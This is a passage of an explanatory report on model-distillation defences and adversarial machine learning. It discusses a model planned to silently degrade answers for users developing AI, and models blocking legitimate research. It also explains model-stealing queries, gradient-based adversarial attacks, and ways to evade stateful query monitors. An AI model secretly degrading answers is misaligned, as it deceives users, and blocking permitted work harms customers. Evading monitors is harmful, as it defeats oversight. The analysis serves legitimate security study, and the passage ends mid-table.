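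If Anthropic's false-positive rate of under 0.1% describes individual requests, a provider that receives 100 million legitimate requests a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. At 0.1%, a programmer whose coding agent sends 200 requests a day might be wrongly blocked once every five days, or far more often if their work resembles distillation.

### Limits on use and charges for blocked requests

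In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three immediate steps for American AI companies: detecting abnormal prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour; subtly altering responses to suspected distillers; and sharing intelligence with other companies. To detect abnormal activity, they suggest comparing each subscriber's usage with the price of the subscription, and looking for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company.

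These signs fit resellers who share out a whole allowance and operators who expect a ban, but they also fit some honest customers. A programmer who buys the most expensive plan for an urgent project may use up a week's allowance in a day.

Limiting requests from new accounts can hinder account farming more than banning the accounts quickly. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, nearly 3 million requests a day, an operator could send about 250,000 requests in the two hours before a ban. With 3,500 accounts, that is about 71 requests each, so an account that costs 30 cents adds less than half a cent to the cost of each answer. If the provider allowed each new account only ten requests on its first day, the account would add 3 cents to the cost of each answer, and the operator would need 25,000 accounts to send the same number of requests. But a limit that low would make a coding agent useless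 to a new customer.

Charging for blocked requests makes each successful attempt more expensive as blocking improves. If each attempt costs q and succeeds with probability r, a success costs q/r on average. At 1 cent an attempt, a success would cost about 2 cents at the 54.0% success rate in OpenAI's test, and $5 at a 0.2% rate. If blocked requests were free, the attacker would pay only for the attempts that got through, and better blocking would add little to the bill. The drawback is that customers also pay when the classifier blocks them by mistake. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* also raises this problem.

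### Open and hidden changes to answers

Providers can also make the output less useful for training, most simply by hiding the model's reasoning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably hid Gemini's reasoning soon after it began showing it because it feared distillation. This also deprived researchers of material that prominent early work on reasoning had built on.

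A provider can also use a visible *fallback*, sending a suspicious request to a different model and telling the user. Anthropic does this with Fable 5 when its safeguards detect attempts at distillation. The distiller then gets answers from a model it didn't want, and a customer flagged by mistake knows what happened and can complain or rephrase the request.

The agencies' recommendation to alter answers "subtly" goes further, because it works only if the customer doesn't notice. They reason that it reduces what distillers gain from a campaign. It also has an advantage over blocking, because an operator who sees a block can switch to another route, and the campaigns in the advisory had software that did this automatically. An operator who doesn't know the answers are worse may pay for them and train a model on them.

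Anthropic had already tried hidden changes for a related purpose. According to the June system card for Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic planned to make the model less effective, without telling users, when they asked for help developing frontier language models. It might rewrite the prompt or adjust the model's internal workings, and it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) drew attention to the plan in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* and objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers. The policy didn't cover distillation attempts, for which the safeguards were visible, but the same objection applies to hidden changes made to stop distillation.

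If the provider in the base-rate example altered the answers of every account it flagged, two-thirds of the affected customers would be honest. They might rely on a bad answer in their work or publish research based on it, and they would have no reason to appeal.

The agencies' own findings also weaken the case for hidden changes. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". A distiller can include questions whose answers it already knows. If a provider spoils a share d of its answers at random, the chance that n such questions expose at least one spoiled answer is

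1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If the provider spoils 5% of its answers, a distiller who asks 100 questions with known answers has a 99.4% chance of detecting the problem, provided they can recognise a spoiled answer. Subtler changes are harder to recognise, but they may also do less damage to the model that trains on them. Honest customers don't expect sabotage and are unlikely to run such tests, so hidden changes may fool them more often than they fool distillers.

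Zhipu's staff moved to another American company's model when Fable's safeguards spoiled their results, which suggests that output changes can work and that distillers notice them. A visible fallback would have the same effect without misleading anyone, so it seems better unless a provider is almost certain that it is dealing with a distiller. Even then, altered answers could harm innocent people, because resellers and companies like Moonshot pass answers on to their own customers.

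### Sharing evidence between companies

Zhipu's move also shows why the NSA, CISA and FBI want companies to share intelligence. The agencies say the Chinese companies spread out their operations so that no single company would see the whole campaign, and recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators.

Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. An indicator might be a network address or a pattern in the traffic. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes cooperation between three competitors, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

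Shared indicators help most when each company has only weak evidence. Suppose an operator has 20 accounts with each of three providers and pays for all 60 with the same 20 cards, using each card once per provider. No provider sees the same card twice, but if the providers compare records, they find 20 cards that each paid for three accounts. This proves nothing alone, because one person might well subscribe to three AI services. But if the accounts also started and stopped sending similar requests within minutes of one another on all three services, the pattern would be hard to explain as coincidence.

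Sharing can also spread mistakes. A customer wrongly banned by one provider can usually go to another, unless that provider has received the same warning and treats it as proof. Providers can reduce this risk by sharing only the indicators, giving them an expiry date, and checking any they receive against their own logs before banning anyone. They don't need to share what customers wrote.

### Costs for researchers, customers and people in excluded regions

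Tim Sweeney, head of the games company Epic Games, complained in November that Claude had blocked some of his work on set theory and accused him of distillation. He said he had used a corporate account for only an hour or two a day, which, if true, makes distillation unlikely. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic заблокировала работу главы Epic Games в Claude* (2026), Anthropic hadn't commented, so outsiders can't tell what caused the block or whether it was a mistake.

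Researchers who train models are more likely to run into these defences. Shao, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used an open model to write training examples, and Claude to send out the tasks and analyse the results. According to *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026), he said Anthropic's system had moved him from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, ended his sessions and blocked further training work. Anthropic hadn't commented on this case either.

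If Shao described his work correctly, the training examples didn't come from Claude, but the block may still have been intentional. The system card passage that Willison quotes also states that using Claude to develop competing models breaks Anthropic's terms, and a system that enforces this rule could treat ordinary academic research as a violation. A provider that considers such research forbidden wouldn't include these blocks in its false-positive rate.

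All customers give up some privacy so that a provider can look for coordinated accounts. In the base-rate example, the provider would have to examine the payments, addresses and timing of 1,999 honest accounts for every fraudulent one. Customers who try to protect their privacy may look more suspicious. AppleInsider.ru's *За что на самом деле блокируют в Claude* describes a journalist whose account Anthropic suspended for "unusual activity", even though he had paid with a card from a supported country. Anthropic rejected his appeal in less than three days. He guesses that the system detected the address of a data centre instead of a home connection, as it would with many privacy services.

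Software developers have had to update some of their products to work with Anthropic's new restrictions on reasoning. Anthropic has lost revenue too, and says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $5 million.

Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they commit to new restrictions. Providers could ask the same about their own measures. Protecting hidden reasoning is easier to justify than blocking research on training models, because few customers need to see the reasoning and distillers value it highly. The case for blocking that research is even weaker when the training data comes from somewhere else.

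People in regions where providers don't sell access have the least protection. Many of the students and programmers who buy from Chinese transfer stations can't open an account under their own names. When a provider bans a reseller's accounts, these buyers lose a service they have paid for and can't appeal, because the provider has no record of them as customers. Many will probably move to another reseller, which may sell their conversations to the companies the ban was meant to stop.

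## Crafting adversarial examples with a copied model

An attacker can use a copied model to work out which inputs will fool the original, though Anthropic worries mainly that rivals will use copies of Claude to compete with it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues used copies to fool image classifiers on platforms run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They trained the copies with as few as 800 queries to a target, seeing only the label it returned for each image. They then used the copies to alter new images, and the targets misclassified most of them.

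### How small changes add up

A model's *loss*, L(θ, x, y), is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. Here x is the input (for an image, a list of pixel values), y is the correct label and θ stands for the model's parameters. Training adjusts θ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves θ alone and changes x to make the loss large:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

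As before, δ is the change and ε is its limit, which here applies separately to each pixel's change, δᵢ. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, ε = 0.03 allows each pixel to become lighter or darker by up to 3% of the full range.

An attacker can't try every possible δ. Even if each pixel could only move up or down by exactly ε, a small picture with 784 pixels would allow 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a shortcut that takes a single calculation, the *fast gradient sign method*:

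δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient, ∇ₓL, has one number for each pixel, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets lighter. The sign function keeps only each number's sign. The attacker therefore lightens every pixel where lightening raises the loss and darkens the others, all by the same amount, ε.

A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows how small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the score. In a model with 1,000 inputs and weights that are all either +0.1 or −0.1, changing one input by 0.02 moves the score by only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. But if the attacker changes every input by 0.02 and chooses each direction so that all the changes move the score the same way, the total shift is 1,000 × 0.002 = 2.0. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out and the total is typically about √1,000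 × 0.002 = 0.06.

Suppose the score starts at 1, which the model converts into a 73% probability that the picture shows a cat. The attacker's change lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 27%. Random noise of the same size typically leaves the probability between 72% and 74%.

For n inputs with weights of average size m, an attacker who changes each input by ε can shift the weighted sum by εmn, while random changes of the same size shift it by roughly εm√n. The attacker's shift is therefore larger by a factor of roughly √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 inputs and nearly 400 for a photograph with 150,000 colour values. This is why a change too small for a person to see can still do great damage to a model's answer.

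Goodfellow and colleagues changed how one network classified a photograph by altering each pixel value by about the smallest amount an ordinary image file can record. They used much larger changes (ε = 0.25) on images of handwritten digits, and another network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. That explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption, that a network is roughly linear around an ordinary input, and found that networks are significantly less linear in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack than in random directions. The linear model still explains how many tiny changes can add up, but it can't fully explain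 why neural networks are vulnerable.

If the network isn't linear, the gradient changes as the image changes, so one big step may miss the most damaging δ. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used many small steps instead, a method called *projected gradient descent*:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. After each step, the projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the limit. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, three steps can take it to 0.53. A fourth step in the same direction would take it to 0.54, so Π returns it to 0.53.

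This method might still get stuck at a δ that is worse than its neighbours but far from the worst possible. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack on each of five images from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different places, but with very similar losses. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better, though they had no proof.

### Copying a model through queries

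Both methods need the gradient ∇ₓL, and calculating it requires the model's parameters θ, which an attacker with black-box access doesn't have. For the simplest models, an attacker can work out θ exactly from the model's answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed how to do this on services where customers trained models on their own data and paid for each prediction.

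Their clearest case is *logistic regression*, a linear model that turns its score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The weights w and the constant β are the parameters. With d inputs there are d weights, and so d + 1 unknown numbers. If the service returns the exact probability p, the attacker can reverse the formula:

w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each answer now gives one linear equation in the unknowns. The attacker can solve for all the unknowns with d + 1 equations, as long as each query adds information that the others don't provide.

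Suppose a spam filter has two inputs, one for whether the message contains a link and one for whether the sender is in the address book. The attacker needs three queries to copy it. A message with neither feature gets a spam probability of 73.1%, which gives a score of ln(0.731/0.269) = 1, so β = 1. Adding a link raises the probability to 88.1%, a score of 2, so the link's weight is 1. A message without a link from a known sender gets 26.9%, a score of −1, so the known sender's weight is −2. The attacker now has a perfect copy and knows that faking a familiar sender would help more than removing a link.

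Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy real models of this kind, and 113 at most. At Google's prices, that would have cost less than 10 cents. On Amazon's service they copied a model that recognised handwritten digits. With 64 inputs and ten possible answers, the model had 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, and they used 650 queries. The attack took 70 seconds and cost 7 cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They attacked only models in their own accounts.

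A service can make copying a model harder by returning only the label, such as "spam", without the probability. Copying a model with two possible answers then took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with probabilities. Models with more than two possible answers took about 26,000, 100 times as many. But at Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, 26,000 queries cost only $2.60, so hiding the probabilities did little to protect a valuable model unless the service also detected the extra queries.

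Copying a model exactly takes more queries the more parameters it has, so it quickly becomes impractical. Papernot and colleagues point out that Tramèr's team needed 108,200 queries to copy a small neural network with 2,225 parameters from its labels alone. An attacker who only wants to fool the original model can use a much less exact copy.

### The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues didn't try to recover the target's parameters. They wanted a substitute whose *decision boundaries*, the places where a small change to the input changes the label, lay close to the target's. They trained it as follows:

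1. They collected a small set of starting images, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. They chose a type of model suited to the task, without knowing which type the target was.
3. They sent the images to the target and recorded the label it gave to each.
4. They trained the substitute on these images and labels.
5. They made a new image from each existing one and went back to step 3 with the larger set.

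The new images in step 5 are what keep the number of queries low. If F is the substitute and F_y(x) is its score for the label y that the target gave to x, the new image is

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x))

This resembles the fast gradient sign method, but its purpose is to create useful inputs to send to the target. It moves each image in a direction that strongly affects the substitute's score, with a step size λ of 0.1. The attacker then uses the target's label for the new image to correct the substitute where its answers are changing fastest. When the researchers used random noise to choose the new inputs, the substitutes failed to learn.

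Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. The researchers then used the finished substitute and the fast gradient sign method to alter the 10,000 images in a standard test set, and sent the altered images to the target. The table gives the results for ε = 0.3. The query counts come from the paper, except for the 9,600 in the first row, which is calculated from the doubling rule.

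| Target | Substitute | Queries | Altered images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network, starting from 150 test images | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | Neural network, starting from 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |
| Amazon | Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% |
| Google | Neural network | 6,400 | 97.17% |

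The targets misclassified only about 5% to 8% of unaltered images, so the alterations caused nearly all of these errors.

The researchers drew some digits by hand on a laptop trackpad to make sure that the attack didn't depend on having images from the same collection as the target's training data. The resulting substitute model recognised only 67% of ordinary digits, but images made with it still fooled MetaMind's model more than three-quarters of the time.

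The researchers also found ways to use fewer queries. They made new images in later rounds from only a random selection of the existing ones, and reversed the direction of the step from time to time. With 2,000 queries instead of 6,400, their logistic regression substitute fooled Google's model 97.72% of the time.

At Amazon's price, 800 queries cost 8 cents. They would also fit within one account under the limit of 1,000 requests a day used as an example earlier, so an attacker wouldn't need to farm accounts at all. (For bigger jobs, Papernot and colleagues note that an attacker could divide the queries among several colluding users, which makes them hard to detect.)

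These results were less alarming than they sound because the researchers, like Tramèr's team, had trained the targets in their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), which covers attacks that query the target repeatedly instead of training a substitute, points out that the Google service was meant for models trained on a user's own data. Google's ready-made image recognition service was a different product, trained on large amounts of Google's data.

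The alterations were also large. A change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 is almost ten times the 8/255 (about 0.03) that researchers now usually allow on small colour photographs. People can still read the digits because the originals are almost entirely black and white, but a colour photograph changed this much would look obviously wrong. The researchers also tested a model they ran themselves, which recognised 43 kinds of traffic sign. It misclassified 64% to 69% of the signs altered by the same amount.

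### Why adversarial examples transfer

The linear example suggests why an image made to fool the substitute often fools the target too. The attacker uses only the sign of each number in the gradient, so the substitute only has to match the signs of enough of the target's weights, not their sizes.

Suppose the substitute has the correct sign for 60% of the 1,000 inputs. Then 600 changes push the target's score the way the attacker wants and 400 push it the other way, so the total shift is 200 × 0.002 = 0.4. That is far below the 2.0 of a perfect copy but over six times what random noise would produce. If the attacker raises the change to each input from 0.02 to 0.1, the shift rises to 2.0. A poor copy can therefore work if the attacker can make bigger changes.

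Papernot and colleagues tested for this kind of agreement by comparing the signs of the gradients in each substitute with those in a target they had trained locally. On a statistical test of whether the two were independent, two sets of random signs scored 596, while the substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, so chance can't explain the agreement. The signs matched most often near the centre of the image, where the digits are. Substitutes that produced less successful attacks also had fewer pixels where the signs usually matched. But the test score was a poor predictor of success, since the substitute with the lowest score had the most successful attack among those they tested. The evidence suggests that shared gradient signs partly explain the attacks' success, but doesn't show that they fully explain it.

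A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), found that adversarial examples also transferred between models trained by different techniques, such as neural networks and decision trees. A substitute of the same type as the target can still work better. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, and after 800 queries, adversarial examples made with a logistic regression substitute fooled it 96.19% of the time, compared with 87.44% for those made with a neural network.

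### When transfer fails

Small changes transfer from the copy to the target much less reliably than large ones. In one set of local tests, 85% of altered digits fooled the target when ε, the size of the change, was 0.5, but only 22% did when ε was 0.25. An attacker who must keep a change invisible is therefore less able to make up for a poor copy by using a larger change.

A substitute with an unsuitable design also does worse. With ε = 0.4, a substitute with the same design as the target fooled it 76% of the time, compared with 43% for one without convolutional layers, the parts of a network that look for local patterns such as edges. Papernot and colleagues say the design has a "limited impact" on success, which seems to understate this difference. They are right that it matters less for larger changes, where success rates for the other designs levelled off between 72% and 80%.

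Training the target to resist attack was the biggest obstacle, but only if the owner did it properly. Papernot and colleagues trained models on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. When the training examples had changes of 0.3, only 1.31% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute fooled the target if their changes were the same size. When the attacker raised the change to 0.4, 10.30% did.

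A developer who trained the target on smaller changes and tested only a direct attack would have thought the model much safer than it was. After training with changes of 0.15, a direct attack with changes of 0.4 succeeded 43.29% of the time, but an attack through a substitute, made without seeing the target's parameters, succeeded 71.25% of the time. Papernot and colleagues call the cause *gradient masking*. The training had made the target's gradients less useful to the direct attack without moving the target's decision boundaries far enough away. The substitute had learned similar boundaries without this training, so its gradients still pointed towards them.

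### Training models to resist

*Adversarial training*, the defence in those experiments, means training a model on adversarial examples together with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues put it in the form that researchers still use:

minimise over θ the average of [the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from before, with the same limit ε, and the developer's problem is outside them. For each batch of training images, the developer uses projected gradient descent to find a damaging δ for every image, then adjusts θ so that the model gives the right answer anyway. As θ changes, old adversarial examples stop working, so the developer has to keep making new ones.

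Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on adversarial examples. When they instead added random noise of similar size to the training images, the error rate stayed between 86% and 90%. We would expect this from the linear example, because random changes mostly cancel out and so teach the model little about changes that don't.

Mądry and colleagues' best models correctly classified over 89% of handwritten digits under the strongest attacks the team tried, and 46% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The figures were over 95% and 64% for attacks made on a different model, so an attacker relying on transfer did worse than one with full access. The team thought these results suggested that "secure neural networks are within reach".

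Progress since then has been hard to judge because so many defences have turned out to be weaker than their inventors claimed. A defence may look strong because its inventor tested it with a weak attack, as happens with gradient masking. The organisers of RobustBench, a public leaderboard set up to deal with this problem, say that over 2,000 papers have appeared on the subject and that it is still unclear which approaches work. They test every model with *AutoAttack*, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the person running it. AutoAttack's creators used it to retest more than 50 defended models. Most were over ten percentage points less robust than reported, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing. AutoAttack remains the leaderboard's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

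*Initial Query*, a test question for language models on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, includes a copy of the leaderboard from about 2024. The top model for CIFAR-10, trained with an extra 50 million synthetic images, classified 93.27% of ordinary images correctly, and 71.07% when AutoAttack could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The 71.07% is a big improvement on 46%, but an attacker with full access could still change the answer for about one in four of the images that the model normally gets right.

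Smaller models do much worse. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares training methods on small networks and gives these figures for two earlier methods, AWP and SOVR. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 categories.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary images | CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, ordinary images | CIFAR-100, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 81.11% | 50.09% | 54.10% | 25.16% |
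| SOVR | 81.90% | 49.40% | 52.10% | 24.30% |

On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack could turn more than half of these models' correct answers into wrong ones. Robust models also tend to be less accurate on ordinary images, a loss that *VanillaBench* (2026) sets out to measure. A company whose customers rarely face attacks may reasonably decide that the protection doesn't justify the extra errors. There is also less evidence for realistic images. *VanillaBench* draws on 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 but only 30 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and the ImageNet tests allow changes of only 4/255.

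All these scores measure resistance to an attacker who has the model's parameters, so they understate how well the same models would resist an attacker working from a copy. But they cover only small changes to individual pixels, not attacks that rotate the image or put a sticker on the object in it.

### Images aimed at models that see and act

Many current AI systems take images as well as text, and some can act on what an image shows, for instance by clicking on a web page. An attacker can therefore aim for a chosen piece of text or action, z, instead of a wrong label. To do this, the attacker looks for a change δ to the image x that maximizes p(z | x + δ), the probability that the system produces z when given the altered image. The gradient methods are the same, but the damage could be much greater. For example, a shopping assistant that mistakes one product for another may spend its user's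 money on the wrong one.

*Auto-ART* cites work that found systematic weaknesses in how agents of this kind connect words to parts of an image and how they use tools. Defending these agents is harder than defending a classifier because adversarial training needs a correct answer for each altered image. A picture of a digit has one correct label, but many actions on a web page could be sensible, depending on what the user asked for.

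Images may also be easier than text to attack with a copied model. A pixel's value can change by 0.02, so the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. Words can't be adjusted this way, and a step in a useful direction may not lead to an actual word. White-box access to a copied language model is therefore less useful for crafting text than access to a copied image classifier was to Papernot and colleagues, although the attacker can still practice on it without limit.

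### Why robustness has become harder to measure

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe even robustness to small image changes as "largely unsolved" after a decade of work. They argue that researchers have since moved on to language models, where the problems are harder to define, to solve and to evaluate. (One of the four authors is Tramèr, and two of the others work at Anthropic.)

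Attacks on image classifiers have an agreed definition. The change to the image must be no larger than ε, and the attack succeeds if the label is wrong. With a jailbreak, there is no agreed limit on what the attacker may write, and people have to decide whether an answer is harmful. Researchers often leave that decision to another language model, which can also make mistakes. Some of these automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers.

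The strongest attacks are also harder to find for language models than for image models. Gradient methods are better than people at making adversarial images, but automated methods still don't match people at writing attacks on language models. A developer can't easily train a model against the strongest attacks if finding each one takes a skilled person. Commercial models are also hard to test because companies often update them without saying so. If an attack that worked in March fails in April, an outsider may not know whether the model has become more robust or the company has only blocked that particular prompt.

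Rando and colleagues also discuss objections to their view. One is that the image problem was always a toy problem, and that researchers are now dealing with real threats. Real threats are a good reason to study language models, but they don't make the results easier to compare. Another objection is that preventing jailbreaks should be simpler than classifying images, since some answers are unacceptable whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so even a rule with no exceptions is hard to enforce.

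The best-supported objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but say that worst-case performance has barely improved. Which matters more depends on the attacker. Someone who tries a single prompt on a commercial model faces something like the average case, but the worst case matters more when an attacker has a good copy of the model, because they can discard a thousand failures offline and send the provider only the input that worked.

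## Query monitoring and the number of accounts an attack needs

An attacker can also find an adversarial example without copying the model. In a *query-based attack*, the attacker sends the target thousands of slightly different versions of one image and watches how its answers change. The provider receives all the failed attempts and can look for them.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a defence that stores each customer's recent queries and bans an account that sends too many similar ones. The attacker then needs a new account to continue, so the paper judged the defence by how many accounts an attack would need.

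### Why the attacker sends near-identical images

The methods in the previous section need the gradient, which an attacker with black-box access can't calculate but can estimate. Suppose a service says that a picture has a 73% chance of showing a cat. The attacker adds a faint pattern of noise, and the figure falls to 72.9%, so that pattern points in a useful direction. Averaging over n random patterns u₁, u₂, … gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

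g ≈ (1/σn) Σ L(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ

Here L is the loss and σ sets the strength of the noise. The noise has to be weak because the gradient only describes how the loss changes very close to x. The attacker then changes the image by a small step and estimates the gradient again.

If the service returns only a label, adding faint noise to a picture usually doesn't change the response. The attacker can instead start with a picture that already gets the desired wrong label and gradually make it more like the original while keeping that label. To replace the missing probability, the attacker requests labels for many close variants of the picture and counts how often each label appears. Chen and colleagues tested an attack of this kind called NES, which by default uses 200 queries for each gradient estimate. They also tested the boundary attack, which moves along the decision boundary in small random steps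 without estimating the gradient. Both attacks produce long runs of images that look the same to a person.

### How the detector compares queries

The detector keeps each account's queries for a limited time, or keeps a fixed number of them. It doesn't compare the images pixel by pixel, because shifting a picture slightly can change most of its pixel values. A neural network, E, first turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar lists to an image and to a rotated, shifted or brightened copy. For each new query q, the detector finds the 50 most similar queries in the account's history and calculates their average distance from q:

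d(q) = (1/50) Σ ‖E(q) − E(qⱼ)‖

It flags the query if d(q) is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that ordinary training images, sent in random order, would trigger a flag 0.1% of the time. Averaging over 50 queries keeps a customer who uploads the same photograph twice from being flagged, since only one of the 50 distances would be close to zero.

In tests on small colour photographs, the researchers let the attacks continue after each detection and counted the detections. NES needed 325,200 queries on average to produce one adversarial example and triggered 6,377 detections. The boundary attack needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks triggered about one detection per 51 queries. This is close to the maximum rate, because the detector clears the account's history after each detection and must collect 50 more queries before it can detect an attack again.

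Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own defence by disguising each query. Their best method used a neural network trained to make the images look different from one another without changing their labels. It succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average. The same method triggered only 12 against a simpler detector that compared raw pixels.

### From queries to accounts

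If an attack needs Q queries and the provider bans an account after b of them, the number of accounts the attacker needs is about

A ≈ Q / b

If an attack takes 100,000 queries and each account is banned after 50, the attacker therefore needs 2,000 accounts. These cost $200 at 10 cents each or $10,000 at $5 each, prices close to those given earlier for a phone verification in Britain and Japan. The queries cost another $150 at the $1.50 per 1,000 that Google charged when Chen and colleagues wrote. Accounts matter much more here than in the campaigns to copy Claude, where a single account often yielded hundreds or thousands of answers.

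Attackers have since found ways to make Q much smaller. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, ran newer attacks against the same detector and nearly always succeeded. The table shows the cost of the accounts needed to make one adversarial example.

| Attack | Queries | Accounts | Cost at 10 cents each | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
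| NES, tested by Chen and colleagues | 325,200 | 6,377 | $638 | $31,885 |
| Boundary attack, tested by Chen and colleagues | 14,720 | 288 | $29 | $1,440 |
| NES with disguised queries | 13,400 | 97 | $10 | $485 |
| HopSkipJump, tested by Feng and colleagues | 1,063 | 21 | $2 | $105 |
| Square, tested by Feng and colleagues | 67 | 2 | $0.20 | $10 |

The Square attack had an easier task than the first three. It used the model's probabilities and could succeed with any wrong label, while Chen and colleagues' attackers saw only labels and had to produce a particular wrong one. But HopSkipJump also used only labels and aimed for a particular wrong one, and almost anyone can afford 21 accounts.

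The provider could respond by making b smaller, but Feng and colleagues point out that this would cause many more false alarms, because honest customers also send a few similar images in a row. Charging more for accounts would raise the attacker's costs just as well, without making the detector less accurate.

An attacker with only one account can avoid a ban by waiting until the detector deletes the account's earlier queries. If the detector stores queries for 100 hours, an attack that would trigger 97 detections takes 9,700 hours, or just over 13 months. If the detector instead stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can displace the suspicious ones by sending 10,000 random queries for each detection it needs to avoid. This raises the cost of queries from about $20 to about $1,500, so buying 97 accounts is cheaper even at $5 each.

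### One record for all accounts

The formula A ≈ Q/b assumes that each new account starts with an empty history. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) removed this advantage by comparing every query with recent queries from all customers. An attacker who switches accounts still sends images that resemble those on record, so spreading queries across accounts no longer helps by itself.

Comparing whole images would be too slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one large photograph with a million others. Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead:

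1. It rounds the image's colour values to coarse steps, which removes many tiny changes.
2. It takes every run of 20 consecutive values and turns each run into a *hash*, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. A small colour photograph gives 3,053 hashes.
3. It keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order as the image's fingerprint.
4. It rejects the query if more than 25 of these hashes match those of any single earlier query.

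Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, and on average fewer than one of the 50 in the fingerprint. The attacker can't work out which hashes those will be, because Blacklight mixes a secret random value into the calculation.

In tests with four collections of images, Blacklight detected four of the five attacks after an average of two to seven queries, and the fifth, the boundary attack, after 19 to 48. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Attackers who continued after each detection beat Chen and colleagues' detector 78% to 100% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to the older detector flagging less than 2% of the attack queries. But that detector is designed to flag one query in 51, and the attacker was supposed to lose an account with each flag. Comparing the two detectors this way is fair only if accounts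 cost almost nothing, as Li and colleagues assume.

A Blacklight fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, so a million queries need about 2 gigabytes of storage. That is about three times as much per query as Chen and colleagues' detector needs, but searching is much faster because Blacklight looks up matching hashes in an index, and the lookup time hardly grows with the number of stored queries. Blacklight clears its records periodically, for instance once a day. An attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the next daily reset would need about three years, even with the fastest attack.

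Li and colleagues measured a false alarm rate below 0.1% for Blacklight, and Feng and colleagues found 0.2% on about a million small photographs. At the higher rate, a service with a million queries a day would wrongly reject 2,000 of them. Each wrong rejection denies an honest customer one answer, which is much less serious than losing an account. However, these figures come from standard collections with few repeated pictures. On a real service, many people may submit the same news photograph on the same day, and Blacklight would treat every copy after the first as part of an attack.

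### Attackers who adapt

Feng and colleagues showed that an attacker can get past Blacklight by learning from which queries it rejects. They tested adapted attacks on four stateful defences, and for every combination of defence and image collection, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more.

| Images protected by Blacklight | Success of ordinary NES | Success of adapted NES | Average queries when successful |
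|---|---|---|---|
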